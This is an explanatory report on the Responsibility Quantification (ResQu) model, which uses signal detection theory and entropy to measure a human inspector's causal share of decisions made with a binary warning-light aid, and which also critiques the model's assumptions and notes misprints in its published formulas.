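# How human and automated detection abilities shape responsibility in human-automation teams

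## Aided detection and the meanings of responsibility

Aided detection is the task of sorting cases into two kinds, such as healthy and diseased tissue, with help from a machine that has already sorted them. Pilots do this when a cockpit alert sounds, and so do radiologists when software marks suspicious spots on a scan. The person usually makes the final decision, but that does not establish how much of the result comes from the person and how much from the machine.

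*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to quantify the person's responsibility. It first appeared as a preprint and was published in *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* in April 2020. The ResQu model combines signal detection theory, which describes how well a detector tells one kind of case from another, with information theory, which provides a measure of uncertainty. In this report, the *aid* is the machine, such as an alert system, a classifier or a decision support system. The *user* is the person who sees the case and the aid's result, and then makes the final decision.

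### The inspector and the light

A factory makes items, and 40 percent of them are defective. An inspector sees one item at a time and decides what happens to it by clicking Accept or Reject. The only property she can judge is length. Defective items are longer on average, but some intact items are long and some defective ones are short, so she can't always tell them apart, however careful she is. The factory has also given her an aid, which classifies each item separately and shows a red light for "defective" or a green one for "intact", but it makes mistakes too.

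Douer and Meyer (2019) told a version of this story to the students in the two laboratory experiments of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, where the items were rectangles on a screen.

At one extreme, an inspector clicks Reject at every red light and Accept at every green one without looking at the item. Her name is on every decision, but anyone with a list of the lights could predict her clicks. At the other extreme, an inspector tapes over the light and judges items by length alone. Most people would fall somewhere between these two, and the ResQu model is an attempt to measure how much of the accept-or-reject decision is the inspector's own.

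### Four senses of responsibility

Measuring responsibility requires first specifying which kind is meant. Neal Tognazzini's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* (2013) distinguishes four senses of the word and refers readers to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for the older discussion. In Tognazzini's example, a party guest knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is causally responsible because his movement made the vase fall. But when the host angrily asks who is responsible, the host wants more than a causal explanation. If the guest did it on purpose, a court might make him pay (legal responsibility), and the other guests might rightly resent him (moral responsibility). The fourth sense is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's duty to look after a child.

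Suppose that a defective item gets past the inspector under a green light and later injures a customer. All four senses then apply to her, and they can come apart:

- Her role responsibility is the duty to inspect every item. Her employer gave it to her before the item existed.
- Her causal responsibility is what she actually contributed to the item's getting through.
- Her legal responsibility is whatever a court can make her pay or suffer for it.
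- Her moral responsibility depends on whether blame would be fair.

In everyday speech, "responsibility" can mean either duty or blame. People who say that a rich country has a "moral responsibility" to help a poor one mean that it ought to help. Philosophers mostly use the phrase differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, for example, is about whether a person stands in the right relation to an action to be properly held accountable for it. Nicole Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011), distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and explains how judgments about one lead to judgments about another. On her account, findings about who caused what and who had which duties help determine who is responsible for an outcome, and then who is liable.

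The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility, but this is useful because judgments of legal and moral responsibility depend partly on it. Tognazzini notes that a person who turns out not to have caused a bad outcome may well escape the legal and moral consequences too. However, a guest who stumbles into a vase has caused the damage and may still deserve no blame. An estimate of the inspector's causal share is therefore evidence about blame, but it isn't enough to determine whether the inspector is to blame.

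Of the meanings of responsibility, role and causal responsibility diverge most easily when a machine joins the work, and Douer and Meyer describe several ways this happens. An employer may give someone a duty without the authority to carry it out, or the user may have the authority but be unable to judge what an opaque machine is doing. The inspector has neither problem, because she may overrule the aid every time and its red and green squares are easy to understand. Her causal responsibility can still shrink if the aid tells defective items from intact ones far better than she can. A sensible inspector will then seldom want to overrule it, so she has less influence on the decisions even though it is still her duty to make them.

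### The responsibility gap

Much of the writing on people and intelligent machines uses the phrase "responsibility gap", which comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias started from the principle that a person can justly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice among actions. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts the consequences. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

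Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. Matthias argued that a responsibility gap arises in such cases because nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He also thought that a human supervisor would not always close the gap. He discussed a program for diagnosing lung cancer that was wanted in places with no experienced pathologist, where no expert would be available to check each diagnosis.

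Douer and Meyer cite Matthias but use his phrase for a different problem, how to divide causal responsibility between a person and a machine. The inspector's aid has little of the unpredictability that worried Matthias, because it follows a fixed rule, does not learn, and has error rates that its maker can state in advance. The problem of dividing responsibility remains in full, because no one can tell from a bin of rejected items how much the inspector added to the lights.

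A ResQu value also would not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described. He argued that statistics about a machine's overall performance do not usefully answer the question of who is responsible for its errors. A ResQu value is also a statistic, since it is an average over a long run of decisions.

### Signals, noise and cutoffs

To say how much the aid adds to what the inspector can already see, we need to describe how well each of them detects defects. Signal detection theory provides a way to do this. The thing to be found is the *signal* (here a defective item), and everything else is *noise* (here an intact item). A detector observes some quantity that tends to be higher for signals and must answer "signal" or "noise".

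In a simple example, intact items average 10 centimetres, defective ones average 11, and both kinds vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The two curves overlap heavily, so an item of 10.7 centimetres could easily be either. The *detection sensitivity*, written d' and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here d' = 1. If the defective items averaged 12.3 centimetres instead, d' would be 2.3 and the curves would overlap much less. At d' = 0 the curves coincide, and the detector can only guess.

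The inspector needs a *cutoff*, a length above which she rejects an item. A defective item above the cutoff is a hit (also called a true positive), and a defective item below it is a miss (a false negative). An intact item above the cutoff is a false alarm (a false positive), and an intact item below it is a true negative. Lowering the cutoff catches more defects but also rejects more intact items, and raising it does the opposite. As long as d' stays the same, moving the cutoff cannot reduce both error rates at once.

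There is a second way to describe the cutoff which turns out to be handier. At any given length, one can ask how many times likelier that length is among defective items than among intact ones. The value of this ratio at the cutoff is the *response criterion*, β. With the scale centred on the midpoint between the two averages, and the standard deviation as the unit, the cutoff c and the criterion are tied together by

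c = ln β / d'

and the two rates that matter most are

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c), false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A neutral criterion is β = 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the cutoff sits exactly at the midpoint, which is 10.5 centimetres for the inspector with d' = 1. She catches Φ(0.5) of the defective items, about 69 percent, and wrongly rejects about 31 percent of the intact ones. With d' = 2.3 the figures are Φ(1.15), or about 87 percent, and about 13 percent.

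A neutral criterion is not always the right one. The best choice for someone working alone depends on how common signals are and on what each outcome is worth:

β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

P is the proportion of signals, and the V terms are the values of a true negative, a false positive, a true positive and a false negative. In the experiments, participants earned one point for a correct answer of either kind, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. The first bracket is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the second is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, so their product is 1. Defects are in the minority, which favours accepting items, but the larger penalty for accepting a defective item favours rejecting them, and the two effects cancel.

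All of this applies to the aid too. It has its own sensitivity, d'A, alongside the inspector's, d'H, and its designers give it a fixed criterion. The model also assumes that, for items of the same kind, the aid's observation errors are independent of the inspector's. If both made the same mistakes on the same items, the aid would add little to her own judgment.

From where the inspector sits, the hit rate is not quite what she wants to know. She sees a red light and wants to know how likely it is that the item is defective. That is the *positive predictive value*. The *negative predictive value* is the chance that an item is intact when the light is green. Douer and Meyer give these figures for the three aids that they used:

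| Aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Defective, if red | Intact, if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d'A = 1, β = 1 | 69% | 31% | 60% | 77% |
| d'A = 2.3, β = 1 | 87% | 13% | 82% | 91% |
| d'A = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 99.6% | 65% | 51% | 99% |

The top row is easy to check by counting. Out of 100 items, 40 are defective, and the weaker aid shows a red light for about 28 of them. It also shows red for about 19 of the 60 intact items. Before rounding, these add up to about 46 red lights, of which 60 percent are correct.

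The aid in the bottom row is exactly as sensitive as the one above it and differs only in its cutoff, which its designers set very low. It therefore misses almost no defects, but its red light is right barely half the time. A user who judged the aid by its red lights alone could mistake it for a poor detector, when it is a good one set to strongly favor false alarms over misses.

Unlike d', predictive values also depend on the proportion of defects. If only one item in 100 were defective, a red light from the aid in the middle row would be right about 7 percent of the time, even though the aid itself had not changed.

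### Theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility

Even with the inspector and the aid described this way, "her share of the decision" can mean three different quantities, and most of the research compares them.

*Theoretical responsibility* is the share of responsibility that an ideal user would have. It is calculated from the two sensitivities, the two criteria and the proportion of defects. The calculation assumes that the inspector knows how good the aid is and optimally combines its light with her own look at the item. The ResQu measure is the uncertainty that remains about her click once the light is known, divided by the total uncertainty about her click.

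*Measured responsibility* is the same ratio, calculated instead from the record of what a real inspector clicked under each light. It doesn't assume an ideal user, so the figure also reflects her errors, such as overruling the aid when she shouldn't.

*Subjective responsibility* is the responsibility people report. In the experiments, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about their own contribution and one statement about the responsibility of another person using the same aid. A rating of 4 doesn't mean a 50 percent share, so researchers have to rescale the ratings before checking whether their pattern matches those of the other two values.

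Theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility could differ widely for an inspector with d'H = 1 who uses an aid with d'A = 2.3. Her theoretical responsibility is low because, if she makes the best use of such a good aid, she has little to add. If she overestimates her own ability and often overrules the aid, her measured responsibility will be considerably higher. Her questionnaire rating of her own responsibility may be close to either value or to neither.

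A high share of responsibility does not mean good work, either. At a neutral criterion, if this inspector copied the better light's answer for every item, her share would be zero and she would get about 87 items in 100 right. If she ignored the light, her share would be nearly 100%, but she would get only about 69 right.

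## How a person should use an imperfect aid

With the better light, the inspector's best procedure is to look at every item and apply a looser or stricter standard depending on the light's color, rather than ignoring the light or simply copying it. Robinson and Sorkin described this in 1985 as the *contingent criterion model*, because the user's criterion depends on the aid's output. According to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), the model has become the most common account of how people work with aids that give only a yes or a no.

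### Two cutoffs

Working alone, the inspector has a criterion of 1 and rejects anything longer than 10.5 centimetres. When a light comes on, the payoffs stay as they were, and the only thing in her formula that changes is P, the chance that the item is defective. That chance starts at 40 percent. After a red light from the better aid (d'A = 2.3, β = 1) it is about 82 percent, and after a green one it is about 9 percent. She puts these figures in place of P:

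β_red = (0.177 / 0.823) × (2/3) ≈ 0.14

β_green = (0.913 / 0.087) × (2/3) ≈ 7.0

Dividing their logarithms by her own d', which is 1, gives cutoffs of −1.95 after red and +1.95 after green. She should therefore reject a red item unless it is shorter than 8.55 cm, and accept a green item unless it is longer than 12.45 cm.

Few items are that short or that long, so she rejects about 98 percent of the red items and about 1 percent of the green ones. Out of 1,000 items, she overrules the light about 16 times and is right in about nine of those cases. With the payoffs from the experiments, this earns her about 707 points, compared with 700 if she copied every light and 260 if she ignored them all. Looking at the items therefore gains her about seven points, and her theoretical responsibility in this case is only 12 percent.

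The calculation leaves out the effort of looking. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that analyses of this kind omit the user's workload, which an aid can raise or lower. An inspector who found the work tiring might reasonably decide that gaining seven points didn't justify a thousand careful looks.

Meyer and Kuchar also use Bayes' theorem to write the two criteria in a form that shows more clearly what they depend on:

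β_red = β* × (aid's false-alarm rate / aid's hit rate)

β_green = β* × (aid's true-negative rate / aid's miss rate)

Here β* is the criterion the user would have without the aid. The better aid's hit rate is about seven times its false-alarm rate, and its true-negative rate is about seven times its miss rate, so a red light divides the inspector's criterion by seven and a green light multiplies it by seven. The base rate and the payoffs affect the cutoffs only through β*. If missing a defect carried a larger penalty, both cutoffs would move down but stay the same distance apart.

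In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the user and the aid both have a d' of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The user's best cutoff without the aid is −0.69, which already favours answering "signal". It drops to −1.32 when the aid gives an alert and rises to +0.31 when it doesn't.

The inspector's own ability matters at the last step, the division by d'H. Suppose her d' were 2.3, with defective items averaging 12.3 centimetres. The two criteria would still be one seventh and seven, but the cutoffs would move closer together, to −0.85 and +0.85, or about 10.3 and 12.0 centimetres, because each centimetre would be stronger evidence. At the cutoff, the item's length exactly balances the light's seven-to-one odds, and she would now need an item only 0.85 centimetres from the midpoint to do that, instead of 1.95. She would reject about 87 percent of the red items and 7 percent of the green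 ones, so she would overrule the light far more often than the less accurate inspector would.

### Effective sensitivity

How good is the pair? The usual measure is *effective sensitivity*, the d' of a single detector that would perform as well as the user and the aid together. To find it, one first needs the pair's hit rate, which is a mixture of the defective items that the aid caught and those that it missed:

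hit rate = HR_A × Φ(d'H/2 − c_red) + (1 − HR_A) × Φ(d'H/2 − c_green)

HR_A is the aid's hit rate, and the two c terms are the user's cutoffs. The pair's false-alarm rate has the same form, with the aid's false-alarm rate in place of HR_A and −d'H/2 in place of d'H/2. The effective sensitivity is the difference between the pair's hit and false-alarm rates after converting each back into standard deviations. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to the article *Leaving money on the table* (2025), sets out the whole calculation. For the less accurate inspector with the better light, the hit rate is 87.8 percent and the false-alarm rate is 12.2 percent, which gives an effective sensitivity of 2.33, compared with 2.3 for the light alone.

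An aid that displayed its raw measurement instead of a color would be more useful. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for any reading is the detector's d' times the reading's distance from the midpoint. If the two detectors err independently, the user can simply add the two logarithms, which gives the more sensitive detector more weight. The average total for defective items then exceeds the average for intact ones by d'H² + d'A², and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives the upper limit for any pair, which Meyer and Kuchar take from work by Pollack and Madans in 1964:

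d'max = √(d'H² + d'A²)

For the inspector and the better light, this is 2.51. She can't reach this value with a light because it shows the same red for a borderline item and a glaring one. She has to treat each as an average red item, whereas the raw reading would have let her overrule the light more readily on borderline items.

Meyer and Kuchar wanted a simple formula for the binary case. For many combinations of abilities they computed the user's best cutoffs, varied the aid's cutoff until the effective sensitivity was as high as it would go, and then fitted a curve to the results:

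d'eff ≈ √(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3·d'H·d'A)

The table compares this with the exact two-cutoff calculation for the inspector's payoffs and an aid criterion of 1.

| User d'H | Aid d'A | Exact, two cutoffs | Approximation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.33 | 2.37 | 2.51 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.44 | 2.37 | 2.51 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

Combining two detectors helps a lot when they are equally good, but little when one is much better than the other. In the approximation, the user and the aid are interchangeable. In the exact figures, the pair does slightly better when the user is the more sensitive detector, because the aid's reading is reduced to a color while the user has their own full reading.

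The preprint of Douer and Meyer's experiments prints the last term of the formula with both sensitivities squared, which must be a mistake. With the squares, two detectors that each have a d' of 2.3 would have a combined d' of only 1.48. Neither Meyer and Kuchar's original nor the version in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* has the squares. Douer and Meyer's optimal values for these four pairings (1.3, 2.3, 2.3 and 3.0) also match the version without squares to within a tenth.

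Even the correct formula is an approximation, and it is too low when one detector's d' is less than 0.3 times the other's. It then gives a sensitivity below that of the better detector alone, although the user could always match the better detector by ignoring the weaker one.

The formula also assumes that the designers have set the aid's cutoff at the best point for the pair. When the aid's criterion is very low (d'A = 2.3, β = 0.03), the less accurate inspector's best cutoffs are −0.43 after red and +4.55 after green, and the pair's effective sensitivity is only 1.43. If she copied the aid's lights, d' would stay at 2.3, but she would reject 65 percent of the intact items and earn about 220 points per 1,000 items, compared with the roughly 420 she earns with her best cutoffs. When the designers and the user want different things, a strategy with higher effective sensitivity can therefore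 earn the user less.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, criticised the usual practice of choosing the threshold that gives the automated monitor its own best detection and false-alarm rates. Their analysis showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and monitor together. They recommended choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind, since the operator has to check the alerts.

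### Assumptions, and what happens when errors overlap

The two-cutoff procedure is optimal only under fairly strong assumptions. The user must be rational and know the base rate, the aid's error rates and her own ability. She and her employer must value the outcomes in the same way, and those values can't depend on the color of the light. If an inspector gets into more trouble for letting a defect through when the light is red than when it is green, her payoffs differ from those in the formula, and so do her best cutoffs. The ResQu model also assumes that none of these quantities changes over time, which Douer and Meyer state as a limitation.

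Her sensitivity also has to be the same under both lights. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people's sensitivity seemed to differ with and without an alert, perhaps because an alert makes them look more carefully.

The most important assumption is that, among defective items and among intact ones, the aid's errors are independent of the inspector's. Their answers still tend to agree, since both depend on whether the item is defective. If the aid measured length, as the inspector does, both would misjudge an unusually long intact item. The aid therefore has to measure something whose variation is unrelated to the variation in length, such as weight.

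How much overlapping errors cost depends on r, the correlation between the two readings among items of the same kind. If the user could see both readings in full, the upper limit would be

d'max = √[(d'H² + d'A² − 2r·d'H·d'A) / (1 − r²)]

For two detectors with a d' of 1, the limit on their combined d' falls from 1.41 with no correlation to 1.26 at r = 0.25 and 1.15 at r = 0.5. It approaches 1 as r approaches 1, where the second detector duplicates the first. Unequal detectors lose the benefit sooner. With d' values of 1 and 2.3, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the limit from 2.51 to 2.34, and at 0.43 the weaker detector adds nothing. A user who sees only a light would achieve a lower d' than these limits.

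Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people watch for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. Joint sensitivity fell as the dependence increased, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its costs. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

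Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, found the same pattern in groups made up only of people. The groups judged displays of nine gauges and did better as they gained members, but worse when the members' information was correlated. Meyer and Kuchar accept that an aid and its operator will often have correlated information, and say their estimates of an aid's benefits are probably too high for this reason.

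### The gap between the cutoffs as a sign of trust

Since the right distance between the two cutoffs can be calculated, the distance a person leaves between them measures how much weight the person gives to the aid. Someone who uses the same cutoff for both colors is ignoring the light, and a wider gap means the person gives it more weight. Douer and Meyer use this gap as a behavioral measure of trust, so they don't have to rely on what people say about their trust in a questionnaire.

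The observed gap has to be compared with the optimal gap, which is wider for a better aid. For the less accurate inspector, the optimal gap is 3.9 with the better light and 1.6 with the weaker one. For the more accurate inspector, it is 1.7 and 0.7. Meyer and Kuchar therefore divide the observed gap, measured in ln β, by the optimal gap. A ratio of 1 means that the person trusts the aid as much as it warrants, a lower ratio means too little trust, and a higher ratio means too much.

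Relying on the aid too little or too much can make the pair perform worse than one of its members alone. If the less accurate inspector leaves only half the optimal gap with the better light, the pair's effective sensitivity drops to 2.10, below the light's own 2.3, so she would have done better to copy the light. The students in the laboratory left a gap of about this size. If the more accurate inspector treats the weaker light as if it were the better one, the pair's sensitivity is 2.22, and she would have done better with no aid.

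Trusting a poor aid too little, or an excellent aid too much, does much less harm than the same error in the opposite direction. The first moves a person towards working alone, and the second towards copying the aid. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should worry most about misplaced trust when the person's and the aid's detection abilities are far apart, because combining them then gains little and misplaced trust can lose a good deal.

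An analyst can't tell from the gap alone how the person reached the decision. Bartlett and McCarley warn that any strategy in which the user tends to agree with the aid will make the criterion appear to shift with the aid's output. One strategy they consider is a coin-flip rule. Suppose the less accurate inspector always judges items against the same 10.5 centimetres, keeps her answer when the light agrees with it, and tosses a coin when it doesn't. Her recorded decisions would imply cutoffs of about −0.7 after red and +0.7 after green. An analyst would report a gap of 1.4, though the inspector never moved her cutoff. The coin tosses would also lower her d', calculated separately for each color, from 1 to about 0.6, but an analyst who looked only at the gap wouldn't notice.

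### Compliance and reliance

A single figure for the gap also doesn't show which light the person is following. *Compliance* means following the aid when it signals, and *reliance* means following it when it doesn't (for the inspector, when the light is green). In a control room, a compliant operator responds to an alarm at once, while a reliant one does other work as long as there is no alarm. Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each.

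Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured both by having people do a similar inspection task without an aid first. The cutoff from that part served as the baseline:

compliance = c_unaided − c_red

reliance = c_green − c_unaided

Positive values mean that the person moved the cutoff in the direction of the aid's advice, and the two values add up to the gap. With the neutral light, the less accurate inspector's compliance and reliance should both be 1.95. With the aid that almost never misses a defect, her compliance should be only 0.43 and her reliance 4.55, so she should accept almost every green item and about a third of the red ones. A supervisor who saw her overrule so many red lights might mistake this correct use of the aid for distrust.

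## Measuring the person's unique contribution with entropy

The gap between the inspector's two cutoffs doesn't reflect how often each color appears. With the aid that almost never misses a defect, about four lights in five are red, so what she does after a green light has little effect on her overall record. The ResQu measure weights each color by its frequency, which Douer and Meyer count as an advantage, and gives a single number between 0 and 1. They build it on a measure from information theory of how predictable a person's decisions are.

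### Entropy

Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, a bet on heads is usually right, and if it has two heads there is nothing left to predict. Claude Shannon's *entropy* puts numbers on these differences. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands on the same side nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are or whether anyone wants them.

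Now suppose a friend watches the fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. After the report, a listener is 90 percent sure of the result, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. This remainder is the *conditional entropy* of the coin given the report. To calculate it, one finds the entropy of X separately for each value of Y and averages the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs:

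H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

The report has removed the other 0.53 bits, which information theorists call the *mutual information* between the report and the coin.

For the inspector, X is her click and Y is the color of the light. H(X) measures the uncertainty about her click when the color is unknown, and H(X|Y) measures the uncertainty that remains once the color is known. The ResQu measure is the ratio H(X|Y)/H(X), which ranges from 0 if she copies every light to 1 if the color doesn't help predict her clicks.

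### The general model

This ratio is a special case of a larger model that Douer and Meyer built from two older ones. The first, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000, divides the work of a person and a machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The inspector's aid takes its own measurement and classifies the item, but she alone selects the action. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the machine can carry out all four stages without the driver.

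The second is Roger Conant's method for tracing information through a system. In *Laws of Information Which Govern Systems* (Conant, 1991), a reprint of a 1976 article, he observed that information theory had focused on two variables, the message sent and the message received, and that its extension to any number of variables was rarely used. Conant treated every variable in a system as a source of messages to the others. A chain of causes and effects then becomes a network of senders and receivers, and entropy measures how strongly its parts depend on one another.

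Douer and Meyer give the machine and the person a variable for each of the first three stages:

| Stage | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Readings Y₁ … Yₘ | Readings X₁ … Xₘ |
| Analysing it | Yₐ, a probability for each possible state of the world | Xₐ, the same |
| Selecting an action | Yₛ | Xₛ |
| Implementing it | Z, the action carried out | Z |

The results of one side's analysis or selection can feed into the other side's analysis. Z depends on what both of them select and on how the designers combine the two selections. The person's share of responsibility is then

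Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's measurements, conclusions and selections are known. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise and loses no information, so they attribute all of this uncertainty to the person.

With an aid that only shows a light, the formula becomes much shorter. The inspector has the final word, so Z is simply her click, X. All that she receives from the machine is the color, Y. This leaves

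Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The short formula differs slightly from the general one because it leaves out the aid's raw reading. Among red items, a very high reading makes a defect more likely than a borderline reading does. Defective items are more likely to be long, and the inspector is more likely to reject long items. The raw reading therefore helps a little in predicting her click, even when the color is already known. Including it would lower her share in the worked case below by less than half a percentage point.

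### The inspector's share

This example pairs the less accurate inspector (d'H = 1) with the better light (d'A = 2.3, β = 1), and 40 percent of the items are defective. She uses her best cutoffs, −1.95 after red and +1.95 after green. The first step is to find how often each combination of light and click occurs.

Take the cell for a red light and a rejected item. Defective items get there if the aid catches them and she then rejects them, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.875 × 0.993, or 0.347. Intact items get there if the aid gives a false alarm and she goes along with it, with probability 0.6 × 0.125 × 0.926, or 0.069. Together they make up about 41.7 percent of all items. The same steps fill the other three cells, shown here per 10,000 items:

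| | She rejects | She accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 4,169 | 81 | 4,250 |
| Green light | 75 | 5,675 | 5,750 |
| Total | 4,244 | 5,756 | 10,000 |

Without knowing what the light showed, we can say only that she rejects about 42 percent of the items. Her choice is then nearly as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, with an entropy H(X) of 0.983 bits.

After a red light she accepts only 1.9 percent of the items, and the entropy of her click is 0.136 bits. After a green light she rejects 1.3 percent, and the entropy is 0.101 bits. Weighting these by how often each color appears gives

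H(X|Y) = 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101 ≈ 0.116 bits

Resp(X) = 0.116 / 0.983 ≈ 12%

She overrules the light on fewer than two items in 100, so her 12 percent share is not the fraction of items she decides by herself. The share is larger than that fraction because entropy rises steeply when a nearly certain event becomes slightly uncertain. If she overruled one light in nine, chosen at random, her share would be about 50 percent.

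The general formula also covers arrangements in which she has less authority. Suppose the factory rewires the machine to reject every red item automatically, and she decides only about the green ones. What happens to an item after a red light is now certain. If she keeps the same cutoff for green items, her share drops to about 6 percent.

### Theil's coefficient

The economist Henri Theil had already devised a measure closely related to this one. His uncertainty coefficient is the fraction of the uncertainty about X that disappears when one learns Y:

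U(X|Y) = [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / H(X)

For the inspector it is about 88 percent. With a single light and a single click, the ResQu share is exactly 1 − U.

Douer and Meyer point to two differences between the share and Theil's coefficient. The share measures the uncertainty that remains rather than the uncertainty removed, and it applies to compound systems with many variables. Neither difference matters much for a binary aid, so the share has the same limitation as Theil's coefficient, which measures how well one variable predicts another but not why. A light can predict a click because the inspector followed it, or because she and the aid both detected the same defect.

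### A misprint in three papers

Anyone who repeats the calculation from the published papers should check the numerator. It is often easiest to get a conditional entropy from the joint entropy H(X,Y), which is the uncertainty about the light and the click taken together. One then subtracts the entropy of the variable that is already known:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

The 2020 article that introduced the model has this formula. Three other papers misprint it as H(X,Y) − H(X): Douer and Meyer's laboratory paper, *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019), and *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020). That expression is the uncertainty about the light for someone who has seen the click.

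The misprint is hard to notice in the worked case because the inspector rejects almost exactly as many items as the light flags, so H(X) and H(Y) are nearly equal and both versions of the formula give 12 percent. For the aid with the very low cutoff (β = 0.03), the correct formula gives 73 percent, the value in the laboratory paper, while the misprinted one would give about 48 percent. Douer and Meyer must therefore have used the correct formula.

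### What the share leaves out

The next table compares five ways the less accurate inspector could respond to the better light. Only the 12 percent figure is a published prediction; the other shares are new calculations from the same formula.

| What the inspector does | Share | Correct decisions | Points per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite of every light | 0% | 12.5% | −1,100 |
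| Copies every light | 0% | 87.5% | 700 |
| Combines the light and her own look in the best way | 12% | 87.8% | 707 |
| Ignores the light and judges by length | 94% | 69% | 260 |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 50% | −200 |

The coin-tosser gets the highest share. This is reasonable as a statement about causes, because the light had no influence on what happened to the items and the factory can't blame the aid for the result. But a manager who wanted to raise the inspectors' shares could do so by making them careless.

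The first two rows have the same share, even though one inspector earns 700 points and the other loses 1,100, because both inspectors' choices are perfectly predictable from the light. The measure counts only what varies from item to item once the aid's output is known. The contrary inspector applies a fixed rule to that output, so the measure doesn't count her contribution, though one could argue that it is large because she turns a good classifier into a terrible one.

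The formula is undefined for an inspector who accepts every item, because her click has no entropy and the share is zero divided by zero. The measure depends on variation in her choices, so it can't capture her decision to accept everything, even if that decision is entirely hers.

Mistakes raise the person's share just as good judgment does. Suppose the inspector normally copies the light but, through inattention, clicks the wrong button on one item in nine. Her share is then about 50 percent, while her accuracy falls from 87.5 to about 79 percent. The formula attributes everything that the aid does not explain to the person, whether it comes from a careful look or a misclick.

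These cases matter much more for measured than for theoretical responsibility. An ideal user doesn't toss coins or do the opposite of what a good warning light indicates, so a high theoretical share means the person has something useful to add. A high measured share could mean the same, or that the person makes many mistakes. One also has to look at accuracy or effective sensitivity to tell which.

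### Agreement without influence

The fourth row of the table is more puzzling, because an inspector who has taped over the light cannot be influenced by it, yet her share is 94 percent instead of 100.

The missing 6 percent comes from the items. A red light means the item is probably defective, defective items tend to be long, and she rejects long items. She therefore rejects about 62 percent of the red items and 34 percent of the green ones, although she never sees the colors. Someone who knows the colors can predict her clicks slightly better than someone who doesn't, and the formula subtracts that improvement from her share.

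The effect grows when both detectors are good. If the inspector and the aid both have a d' of 2.3 and she ignores the light, she rejects about 74 percent of the red items and 19 percent of the green ones, so her share is only about 77 percent. If both were perfect, every click would match its light and her share would be zero, even though she had worked everything out for herself.

Douer and Meyer state that the share is 1 if, and only if, the person's action is independent of the aid's output. This is mathematically correct, but a person who ignores the aid can still act in ways that statistically depend on its output. If the person and the aid both have some detection ability, their answers will be related through the true state of the items.

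An analyst who knows which items were defective can remove this effect by comparing lights and clicks separately for defective and non-defective items. If T is the true state of an item, the ratio becomes H(X|Y,T)/H(X|T). The inspector who ignores the light then gets 100 percent, as she should, and the one who uses it in the best way gets about 19 percent instead of 12. This adjusted ratio is not part of the ResQu model, and it measures something somewhat different because it excludes all the variation in the inspector's clicks that the true state explains. It also requires knowing whether each item was defective, which many employers would learn late or never.

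### The case for a unique, averaged share

Douer and Meyer defend the measure by defining it as the person's unique contribution, the part of the outcome that the machine's variables don't account for. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023), they explain a share of zero by noting that the same outcomes would have occurred without human involvement.

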